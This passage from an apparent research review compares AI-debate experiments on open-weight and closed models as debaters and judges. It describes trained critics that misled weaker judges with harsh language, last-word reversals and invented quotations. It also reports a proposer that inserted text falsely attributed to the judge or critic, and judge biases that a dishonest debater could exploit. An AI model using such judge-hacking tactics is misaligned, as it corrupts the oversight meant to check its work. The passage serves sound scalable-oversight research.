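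The fully trained debater beat the version trained only by imitation in 82.5% of their debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained debater argued than when two copies of the imitation-only version did (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants also made them more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how fast the honest debater's advantage grew. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of 269 rating points. The judge's accuracy averaged 77% over all stages of training. If it rose from 75% to 79%, the advantage grew from 191 to 230 points, or about 0.15 points for every point of aggregate rating. Training the model to persuade increased the honest debater's advantage, but it increased the model's general persuasiveness far more.

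This is the best evidence that a growing advantage does not require a closed debater. All the debaters were versions of one model, so differences between base models cannot explain the trend, as they could in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The result also counts against the idea that the advantage is only a reluctance to lie. The training rewarded the model for defending wrong answers as much as right ones, so it should have removed any reluctance that remained after imitation, yet the judge became more accurate.

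The trend also held on questions that were hard for the debater. On about a third of the questions, the imitation-only version preferred to defend the wrong answer when given the choice. The judge was right on 65.7% of these after debate and 56.7% after consultancy.

### What the trained debaters had learned

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out where debate's benefit came from. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately scores a consultant for each answer, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case.

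| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the gain over single consultancy comes from hearing both sides. Letting the debaters reply adds at most two points. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which have no replies, as after two-turn debates.

The debaters seem to have helped mainly by showing the judge more of the story. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the imitation-only version. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the trained judge. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they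 had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

Since the result depended so heavily on quotations, it may also depend on hidden text, as the earlier result from prompted debaters did. The trend appeared with Llama3-8B and not with Claude 2, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the 2024 finding required closed models. But this contrast is weak evidence because the two experiments differed in many other ways. For instance, Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw an opponent's argument and trained against a different judge.

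### Qwen3 critics learn to mislead the judge

The training studies of 2026 no longer assigned debaters a side. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained models in a proposer-critic debate. They argue that developers would mostly use a trained model's solutions without any debate, so the most important result is whether the solutions improve. A proposer's solutions cannot improve if the researchers choose its answer for it.

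Both debaters were copies of the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker than the debaters, or an untrained copy of the Qwen model. The team compared four kinds of training:

- The judge rewards the proposer, and there is no critic.
- The critic speaks once after the proposer.
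- The critic speaks, the proposer replies, and the critic speaks again.
- The proposer earns a reward for the true answer, with no judge.

Training on true answers should set a ceiling, because it rewards exactly what the researchers want. Training without a critic should do worst.

The share of correct solutions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate training ended between the run without a critic and the ceiling, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four were indistinguishable, probably because that judge identified correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

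After the first 50 training steps on the longer debate, the Llama judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and then declare it "INCORRECT" in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

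Solutions kept improving even though the judge rejected so many good ones, because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that earn more than the average. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. A correct solution still earns 0.20 on average and an incorrect one 0.05, so training continues to favour correct solutions. The proposer would lose this incentive only if the judge rejected correct and incorrect solutions equally often.

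Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gets no reward for admitting that a solution is right. The critic also has the last word. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also report misaligned incentives after training models on long texts with a related protocol, even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

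The evidence of better solutions is weaker than the evidence of judge hacking. The published curves come from one random seed, so they don't show how much a repeat would vary. Wells and colleagues also put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the run without a critic, and the debate prompts included an instruction to seek the truth. They present the experiment as an illustration and don't claim to have ranked the methods.

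### A Gemini model trains under a weaker judge

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a more favourable result with a closed model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a dataset and a training algorithm that Google has not published. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward comes from another model's verdicts.

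One debate runs as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution for the judge.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a critique of no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Going over the limit costs it reward.
3. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

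The same model plays both debating roles and learns from both, while the judge never changes. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The debater started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the experiment simulates a company using an older model to supervise the training of a newer one.

| Training | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
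| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The proposer's accuracy was 72.6% when it was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when it was trained on true answers, so adding a critic recovered 45% of the gap. Khan and colleagues calculated performance gap recovered from the judge's accuracy, not the proposer's.

The 45% is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the team's interval, the same two-point gain would recover about two thirds of the gap. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

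Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the proposer's reward kept climbing. The judge's Matthews coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, declined steadily. The proposer had learned to insert text falsely presented as coming from the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

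With a critic, the judge's Matthews coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not resort to these tricks late in training. A developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near the peak is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the example of code that should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. Developers have no automatic way to detect when a model has stopped getting better at writing maintainable code.

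Slower learning may explain some of this stability, because a proposer that changes more slowly takes longer to discover tricks. For debate, the team cut the learning rate (the size of each update) to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. But debaters from neighbouring stages of training stopped clearly improving on each other after about 40% of the run, and the tricks still had not appeared by the end. Training without a critic at the lower learning rate would show whether slower learning is part of the explanation.

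Training also reduced the concessions that complicate experiments with prompted models, which the critic made often at first but rarely by the end. In some runs, the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while in another it told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Both prompts produced the same fault-finding critic, so the reward had overridden the honest-broker instruction.

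When the team told the proposer to give incorrect final answers, its accuracy started much lower, but training on the reward still raised it to about the usual peak. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. That fits Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the proposer also recovered without a critic, so the recovery didn't depend on having an opponent. In contrast, a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors because the judge believed them.

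### Do open weights explain the different verdicts on debate training?

Debate training damaged the judge's verdicts with an open-weight model and protected them with a closed one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their finding with the worsening judge hacking in Wells and colleagues' runs. Other differences between the experiments explain this difference better than access to the weights does.

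| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Qwen3-30B-A3B (open-weight) | Gemini 2.5 Flash class (closed) |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens for each output | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Solutions, compared with no critic | Better with the Llama judge | Better |
| Judge's verdicts during debate training | Much worse with Llama, somewhat worse with Qwen | Mostly stable |

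In both experiments, a proposer that trained against a critic under a weaker judge produced more accurate solutions than one that trained without a critic. The two teams disagree only about what happened to the judge.

Critique length is the most convincing explanation for that disagreement. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the Gemini critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The closed model therefore failed in much the same way as the open-weight one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Even with a 150-word limit, their critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The Qwen critic's limit of 768 tokens allows roughly 575 English words, nearly four times as many, and in the longer debates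 the critic could write that much twice.

This comparison is strong because the debater and judge stayed within one model family while the word limit changed, but the team gives no figures for the unrestricted runs. A 150-word limit may also be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues emphasise that MATH was too easy for Qwen3-30B-A3B. An easy dataset could well encourage judge hacking. If the proposer solves 90% of the problems, a critic that convinces the judge only of real errors can win at most 10% of the debates. Learning to discredit a fifth of the correct solutions would raise that to 28%. Against a proposer that solves 60%, learning to do the same would raise the critic's wins only from 40% to 52%. But the Gemini critic came to dominate the unrestricted debates on problems that were not too easy, so judge hacking does not require an easy dataset.

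They also think the easy dataset led Wells and colleagues to handicap the Qwen model by cutting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Wells and colleagues mention the limit when they estimate the cost of a run. Whatever the reason for the limit, a critic that can reason only briefly may miss the real error and rely on rhetoric instead. Neither team varied only the reasoning limit, so its effect is unknown.

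Full retraining is a weaker explanation. The Google team updated all of the model's weights and lists this as one difference from the work of Wells and colleagues. But full retraining gives a model more freedom to learn tricks, so it should make judge hacking more likely. Arnesen and colleagues trained only adapters, and their debaters became more helpful to the judge.

The critic's incentive cannot explain the difference either, because both teams rewarded the critic for every rejected solution. In the Google team's main debates, the critic also had the last word. Those rules can evidently produce stable verdicts when critiques are short, but they are riskier with a weak judge. When the team stopped Flash Lite from reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and write in capitals, even under the usual rules. Letting the proposer reply made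 the verdicts more reliable again.

Both open-weight and closed models can also learn to exploit a judge when trained without an opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics. The share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Gemini, a closed model, showed the same divergence between reward and accuracy when trained without a critic.

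Nobody has trained open-weight and closed models under the same debate rules, so we don't know whether they respond identically to debate training. Researchers outside Google could at least test the effect of the word limit by repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with critiques of 100 words. A run of 100 steps cost about $250. Only Google can train Gemini under the rules that misled the Llama judge.

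### Does the critic need training?

Training a critic can teach it to mislead the judge, so a developer might prefer to leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments are relevant to this choice. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

Best-of-N can strengthen one debater at a time, using a ranking based on the judge's scores. If a pool holds N solutions and one of them has rank r, with N as the best, the chance that best-of-n sampling picks it is:

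(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected instead of 2%, and one of the top ten is selected 89% of the time. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, so a larger n favours the most damaging critiques.

Adding a critic generally helped, but making the critic stronger made almost no further difference. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. On those first two tasks, debate also beat giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens to think with, so the gain did not come from longer outputs alone.

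The Google team came to the opposite conclusion about the critic. In its preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and it considers training both sides together essential. The two findings need not conflict, because reinforcement learning can carry a trick from one question to the next, while best-of-N picks a winner separately for each question and so cannot, a limitation that Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. When the Google team trained on a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem. A proposer in training could therefore learn what a fixed critic always overlooks, which selection among 50 solutions to one problem would never reveal.

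The main debater was closed in both cases, so this disagreement is not between open and closed models. It shows that results from selection do not reliably predict the effect of training a critic.

### Which of these results concern the honest debater's advantage?

Only the two studies that assigned sides measure the advantage.

| Study | Debater | Sides assigned | Main measure | What it bears on |
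|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Closed | Yes | Separate ratings for each side, judge accuracy | The advantage, directly |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Open-weight | Yes | Judge accuracy when two copies debate | The advantage, after conversion |
| Wells and colleagues | Open-weight | No | Accuracy of solutions and verdicts | Whether training improves solutions and keeps verdicts reliable |
| Arcadia Alignment | Mostly closed | No | Accuracy of selected solutions | Whether selection improves solutions |
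| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Closed | No | Accuracy of solutions, Matthews coefficient | Whether training improves solutions and keeps verdicts reliable |

For trained debaters, the evidence that the honest debater's advantage grows comes from only one open-weight model, one closed judge and one set of stories. The proposer-critic experiments come closer to testing whether the incentive to win makes a model's answers more truthful, which is what Irving and colleagues wanted from debate. But Wells and colleagues found that a proposer can become more accurate while the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so better solutions are not evidence of a larger advantage.

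Their critic does give some reason to worry that training shrinks the advantage. When the critic attacks a correct solution, it argues for the wrong verdict, and it won more of these debates as training went on. If its success against incorrect solutions rose by less on the rating scale, being right became less of an advantage. The comparison is still unfair, because correct solutions tend to belong to easier problems. A cleaner test would have two copies of the trained Qwen model debate each problem, one defending a correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and repeat this with checkpoints from each stage of training.

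## Does the result depend more on the judge than on the debaters?

Debate experiments can use different kinds of models for the debaters and the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained an open-weight debater but used a closed judge. Carro and colleagues had a closed model debate itself and showed the debates to both closed and open-weight judges. If debate fails to help in such a study, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the arguments or the judge caused the failure.

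Suppose the honest debater exposes the opponent's error in 80% of debates, and the judge guesses whenever it sees no error. A judge that notices every exposed error is right 90% of the time, while one that notices only half of them is right 70% of the time. But the better judge would also be right only 70% of the time if a weaker debater exposed the error in only 40% of debates.

Researchers can separate the judge's effect from the debaters' by keeping the debates fixed and changing the judge. When Elasky and colleagues did this, debate helped less when the judge was better at working alone. Carro and colleagues used the same approach with people and eight models in an experiment published in October 2026.

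### The same debates for people and eight models

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as mirror life, exoplanets and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no text that the judge could not see. The researchers instructed the debaters not to concede, so the honest side could not win by its opponent's concession.

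One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research, then gave up because the idea was not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off routes across America. The dishonest debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has never heard of Concorde has no quotation to check and must decide which account is more believable.

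Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. The table gives the results for people and for models without induced beliefs. The last column shows the honest debater's advantage, calculated from accuracy after the debate.

| Judge | Weights | Before | After | Change in points | p | Advantage in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.028 | 53 |
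| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 0.044 | 390 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 0.16 | 550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 | 409 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | 1.0 | 299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | 0.068 | 230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 0.48 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 0.17 | 91 |
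| Gemma-3-4B | Open | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | < 0.01 | −17 |

The debater is the same in every row, but its advantage ranges from −17 to 550 points. Much of that range reflects what the judges already knew, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of the debates' effect. That change also varies widely, from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 25.

The study divided 507 human participants among five experimental conditions, and the result in the table comes from 92 of them, who each judged one debate. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. The group's final accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected some initial mistakes but did not make people reliable judges. Among the 80 people who went through consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

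The closed judges had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly before the debates. Only GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater to benefit. But GPT-5.2 started out about as accurate and still improved, so closeness in ability is not a full explanation. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, which suggests that persuasive text misleads it with or without an opposing debater.

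All three open-weight judges did worse after debate. The p-values for Qwen and Llama do not show that their accuracy stayed the same. Carro and colleagues corrected the open-weight results for 18 comparisons at once, which makes a real change harder to confirm.

The three open-weight models have between four and eight billion parameters, and all are much less capable than the closed judges. Because the experiment included no large open-weight judge, it can't separate any effect of open weights from the effect of size, so these results are not evidence that open weights make a worse judge.

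### Small judges followed the order of the arguments

Carro and colleagues showed the judges every debate in two versions, with the correct side's arguments placed either first or second. The order made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 but a large difference to the open-weight judges. Without induced beliefs, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's scores were 67.7% and 27.3%.

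Suppose a judge automatically picks the first side in some debates and weighs the arguments in the rest. Llama's scores would then mean that it picked automatically in about 41% of debates and was right in about 72% of the others, which is close to its accuracy before the debates. The order of the sides could explain nearly all of Llama's decline. Gemma would have picked automatically about as often but would have been right in only 46% of the remaining debates, so something in the arguments must have misled it too.

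Averaging over both orders prevents a judge's habit of choosing by position from favouring the honest or the dishonest side. The habit still pulls accuracy towards 50%, because verdicts based on position carry no information about the truth. A study with such a judge may find no benefit from debate even if the honest debater argued well every time.

### Could the induced beliefs have hidden a benefit?

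In most of their experiments with models, Carro and colleagues gave the judge a belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They wanted half of the judges to start out wrong, as many people do, so they could test both whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs and whether it damages correct ones.

The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before its task. The prompt stated the belief and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". A second method added a persona with attributes such as religion and political affiliation.

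The third method, persona capping, changes the model's internal state and therefore requires access to its weights. The researchers first had each open-weight model answer questions in the role of characters likely to hold the right belief, such as an astronomer, or the wrong one, such as a sceptic who fears flying. They compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, with those behind its ordinary answers. The average difference gives a direction v. At eight of the model's layers, they then adjusted the activations h as follows:

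new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v measures how strongly the model's state points towards the character. If the product falls below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, the formula leaves the state unchanged. With capping alone, Qwen and Llama chose the false statement only 37% and 34% of the time when the researchers tried to induce the wrong belief. Methods that stated the belief in the prompt were more effective.

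The next table shows accuracy before and after debate, both with the system prompt alone and for people who already held a correct or incorrect general belief.

| Judge | Started with the correct belief | Started with the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
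| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

The induced beliefs can produce a null result on average. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%, because an 11-point loss in one group offset most of a 13-point gain in the other. The instructions may have caused this. After the debate, the prompt told judges to use only their stated belief and the arguments, to ignore their general knowledge, and to change their minds only for sufficiently strong reasons. A model that follows these instructions will appear hard to persuade. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handled conflicting instructions rather than whether the debate persuaded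 them.

But the induced beliefs cannot explain the whole pattern, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly despite them, and the small models also lost accuracy without them. However, the published prompts include only one final question for a single judge, and it contains the instruction to ignore general knowledge. If judges without an induced belief also received that instruction, some of their decline may come from setting aside facts they had used before the debate.

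### The same Qwen judge on claims about COVID-19

A year earlier, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested one of these small open-weight judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and debate looked much more useful. Two copies of GPT-4o, given reference sources to cite, debated whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

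| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |

The small open-weight judge did as well as GPT-4o, a much more capable closed model, on debates by the same debaters. This is evidence against the idea that open weights themselves make a judge fail, and it casts some doubt on the idea that small judges cannot use debate.

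Qwen's accuracy was about 52% after consultancy and 19 points higher after debate. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Much of the difference may therefore come from Qwen being easily persuaded by a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues compared debate only with consultancy in their main results, so it is unclear whether debate made Qwen more accurate than it would have been alone.

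In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Qwen scored 58.6%. The later debaters were stronger and had no sources, and the questions were different. Any of these differences could explain the lower score. The lack of sources is a plausible cause because sources give a judge who knows little about the subject something more specific to weigh than two confident accounts.

Judges' prior beliefs made little difference to their accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, in which 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics judged 448 debates in total. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics' from 62.0% to 69.0%. The two groups started at nearly the same accuracy because a general view of the pandemic does not settle a narrow claim about masks. In Carro and colleagues' questions, the false general belief implies the false specific statement, so a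 mistaken judge has a much stronger bias to overcome.

Mainstream judges benefited most from hearing a second side. They changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics did 4.7 points better with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was not significant.

### Errors that a debater can predict

A judge's average accuracy can hide systematic errors, which are a more serious weakness. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that these errors could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a question into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can answer. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute also identifies systematic human error as a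 weak point of debate.

Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game shows how a judge's errors can decide a debate even when they are rare. Suppose the judge always mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime but makes no other errors. Alice claims one prime too many in a range that includes 91. Each time she splits the range, she puts the extra prime in the half containing 91. Bob correctly says that this half's count is wrong, but his objections lead to 91, where the judge rules for Alice. She can win with a false total every time. If the judge's rare errors were random instead, Alice could not plan for them.

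Experiments have found judge errors that a debater could exploit. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistakes people made after debates and found that 29% involved a dishonest debater playing to the judge's false intuition. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most human judges sided with the biased debater. The open-weight judges' preference for the first argument is equally predictable, and it did little to help either side in Carro and colleagues' experiment only because the researchers controlled the order.

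Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, since its members are less likely to share an error. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's separate verdicts in threes and took the majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after. They found that voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy.

Discussion among the copies could favour the wrong answer. In panels of three that did not have to agree, minority judges with the correct induced belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while minority judges with the wrong belief adopted the right answer in only 17.7%. Panels of seven drawn from several closed models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. None of the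 panels included an open-weight judge.

### Is there a minimum level of judge ability?

A minimum level of ability in the judge explains the results better than whether the judge is closed or open-weight. Debate has helped some judges of each kind and failed to help others. It helped the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B in Elasky and colleagues' coding experiments and the closed GPT-5.2 in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

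The weakest judges in earlier studies mostly fit this explanation. Debate did not help Gemma 7B in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and it did not help Qwen3-4B on code. Wells and colleagues' trained critic misled Llama 3.1 8B, which was also a judge in Carro and colleagues' study. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed model, had trouble with longer debates in Khan and colleagues' study.

The judge's ability also matters when access stays the same. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped their closed judge from reasoning, its verdicts became much less reliable during training with a single critique, although its weights had not changed.

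However, the same experiment suggests that how capable a judge must be may depend on the form of debate. When the proposer could reply to the critic, training under the weakened judge produced almost as many correct solutions as training under the normal judge with a single critique. Qwen2.5-7B's better results with debaters who could cite sources also support this.

The relevant ability cannot simply be knowledge, and it isn't size either. People knew less about Carro and colleagues' topics than any of the models did, yet they gained the most. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B was 87.8% accurate at judging whether answers were correct, and the best single judge, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4, reached 89.6%. Judging a debate is a different skill from judging answers, as Qwen3-4B's failure to benefit in Elasky and colleagues' study suggests.

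The weak judges seem unable to weigh one argument against another without being swayed by order, length or confidence. Judges that can do this may still gain little from a debate if they already know the answer. Carro and colleagues therefore suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not far weaker. Human judges do not fit this pattern easily, because the gap between them and the debaters was probably the largest, yet they still improved. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not vary this gap directly.

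The judge can affect the size of the honest debater's advantage more than the debater does. For a single debater, the advantage ranged from −17 to 550 points across judges. It is harder to tell from judges alone whether the advantage grows with persuasiveness. A judge that decides by the order of the arguments would flatten any trend, so a flat result from a small open-weight judge is weak evidence that there is no trend.

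## What else differs between open-weight and closed models, and how could a study separate it from ability?

Publishing a model's weights does not change how the model argues. If open-weight and closed debaters have different advantages, the cause must be something else that tends to differ between the two groups. Ability is the obvious candidate, because open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. Training, earlier exposure to the questions and API limits could also change the measured advantage, even between models of equal ability.

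### Honesty training

Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the incorrect answer. On benchmarks such as MMLU, a debater would sometimes write a false solution and then point out its own errors. Rewording part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions.

Honesty training makes a model more likely to concede when it is assigned the wrong answer. These concessions help judges pick the right answer, so they inflate the honest debater's measured advantage. This bias favours closed models only if their developers train more for honesty, and most developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to compare.

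Researchers could measure how much of the honest debater's advantage comes from honesty training by testing a helpful-only model, which gets none. Khan and colleagues expect such models to debate better on the benchmarks where concessions were common, but neither they nor Kenton and colleagues tested one in 2024.

Arnesen and colleagues came closest to this test. They retrained a Llama 3 debater in a way that rewarded both sides equally, and its advantage remained. But they started from a single model, so they could not measure how much its earlier honesty training had contributed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a closed model but did not assign sides, so their study has no figure for the advantage.

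### What the debater already believes

A debater that never concedes might still argue better for an answer it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* with questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

They asked four closed models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 such questions, five times each. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its stance, which left 145. Every model debated every other and argued both positions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The prompts forbade concessions.

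All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they already believed, but the size of the gap did not follow their overall strength as debaters. In debates where the two sides took turns, the gap was fairly small both for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest.

The judge's own opinions may explain part of the gap. On a typical question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' moral views, it would have favored the positions they believed. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-chat rated pairs of arguments by the same model and found those against the model's beliefs clearer, more relevant and better supported. This supports the explanation, since it shows that the debaters did not write obviously worse arguments for positions they rejected.

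If belief does help, it could produce a growing advantage by itself. Suppose that arguing for a belief is worth B rating points and that a debater believes the correct answer on a share p of the questions. Belief then adds roughly this much to the honest debater's advantage:

advantage from belief = (2p − 1) × B

If B is 60 points, a model that believes the correct answer 60% of the time gains 12 points, and one that believes it 90% of the time gains 48. More able models usually believe the correct answer more often, so their advantage would grow even if the truth were no easier to defend than a lie. Closed models would therefore show a larger advantage wherever they are more able.

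Belief cannot explain the whole advantage of Arnesen and colleagues' open-weight debater. On the questions where its early version preferred to defend the wrong answer, the judge still picked the correct one 65.7% of the time, an advantage of 113 points.

### Earlier exposure to the questions

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) tested how this affects debate. In its format, one model defends the official answer to an exam question, while the other is told that this answer is wrong and has to propose an alternative. A judge who does not know the official answer can pick a winner or ask for another round. If the judge has not picked a winner after five rounds, the defender wins.

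Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the 50 test questions and compared it with the original. Both versions debated DeepSeek V3, a much stronger open-weight model.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training on the test | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the questions | 50% | 82% |
| Debates won when defending the official answer | 22% | 26% |
| Debates won when attacking the official answer | 12% | 6% |

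The model answered far more questions correctly but did not debate better overall. It won 46% of its debates against its original version. Cao and Zhao conclude that it had memorised the answers without understanding them.

For the honest debater's advantage, the difference between the two roles matters more than the total. The model got better at defending and worse at attacking, which widens the gap between its correct and incorrect ratings by about 170 points in the rating formula. Memorising the answers may have made it worse at arguing against them. However, with 50 debates in each role, the model won only two more as defender and three fewer as attacker, so the change could easily be chance.

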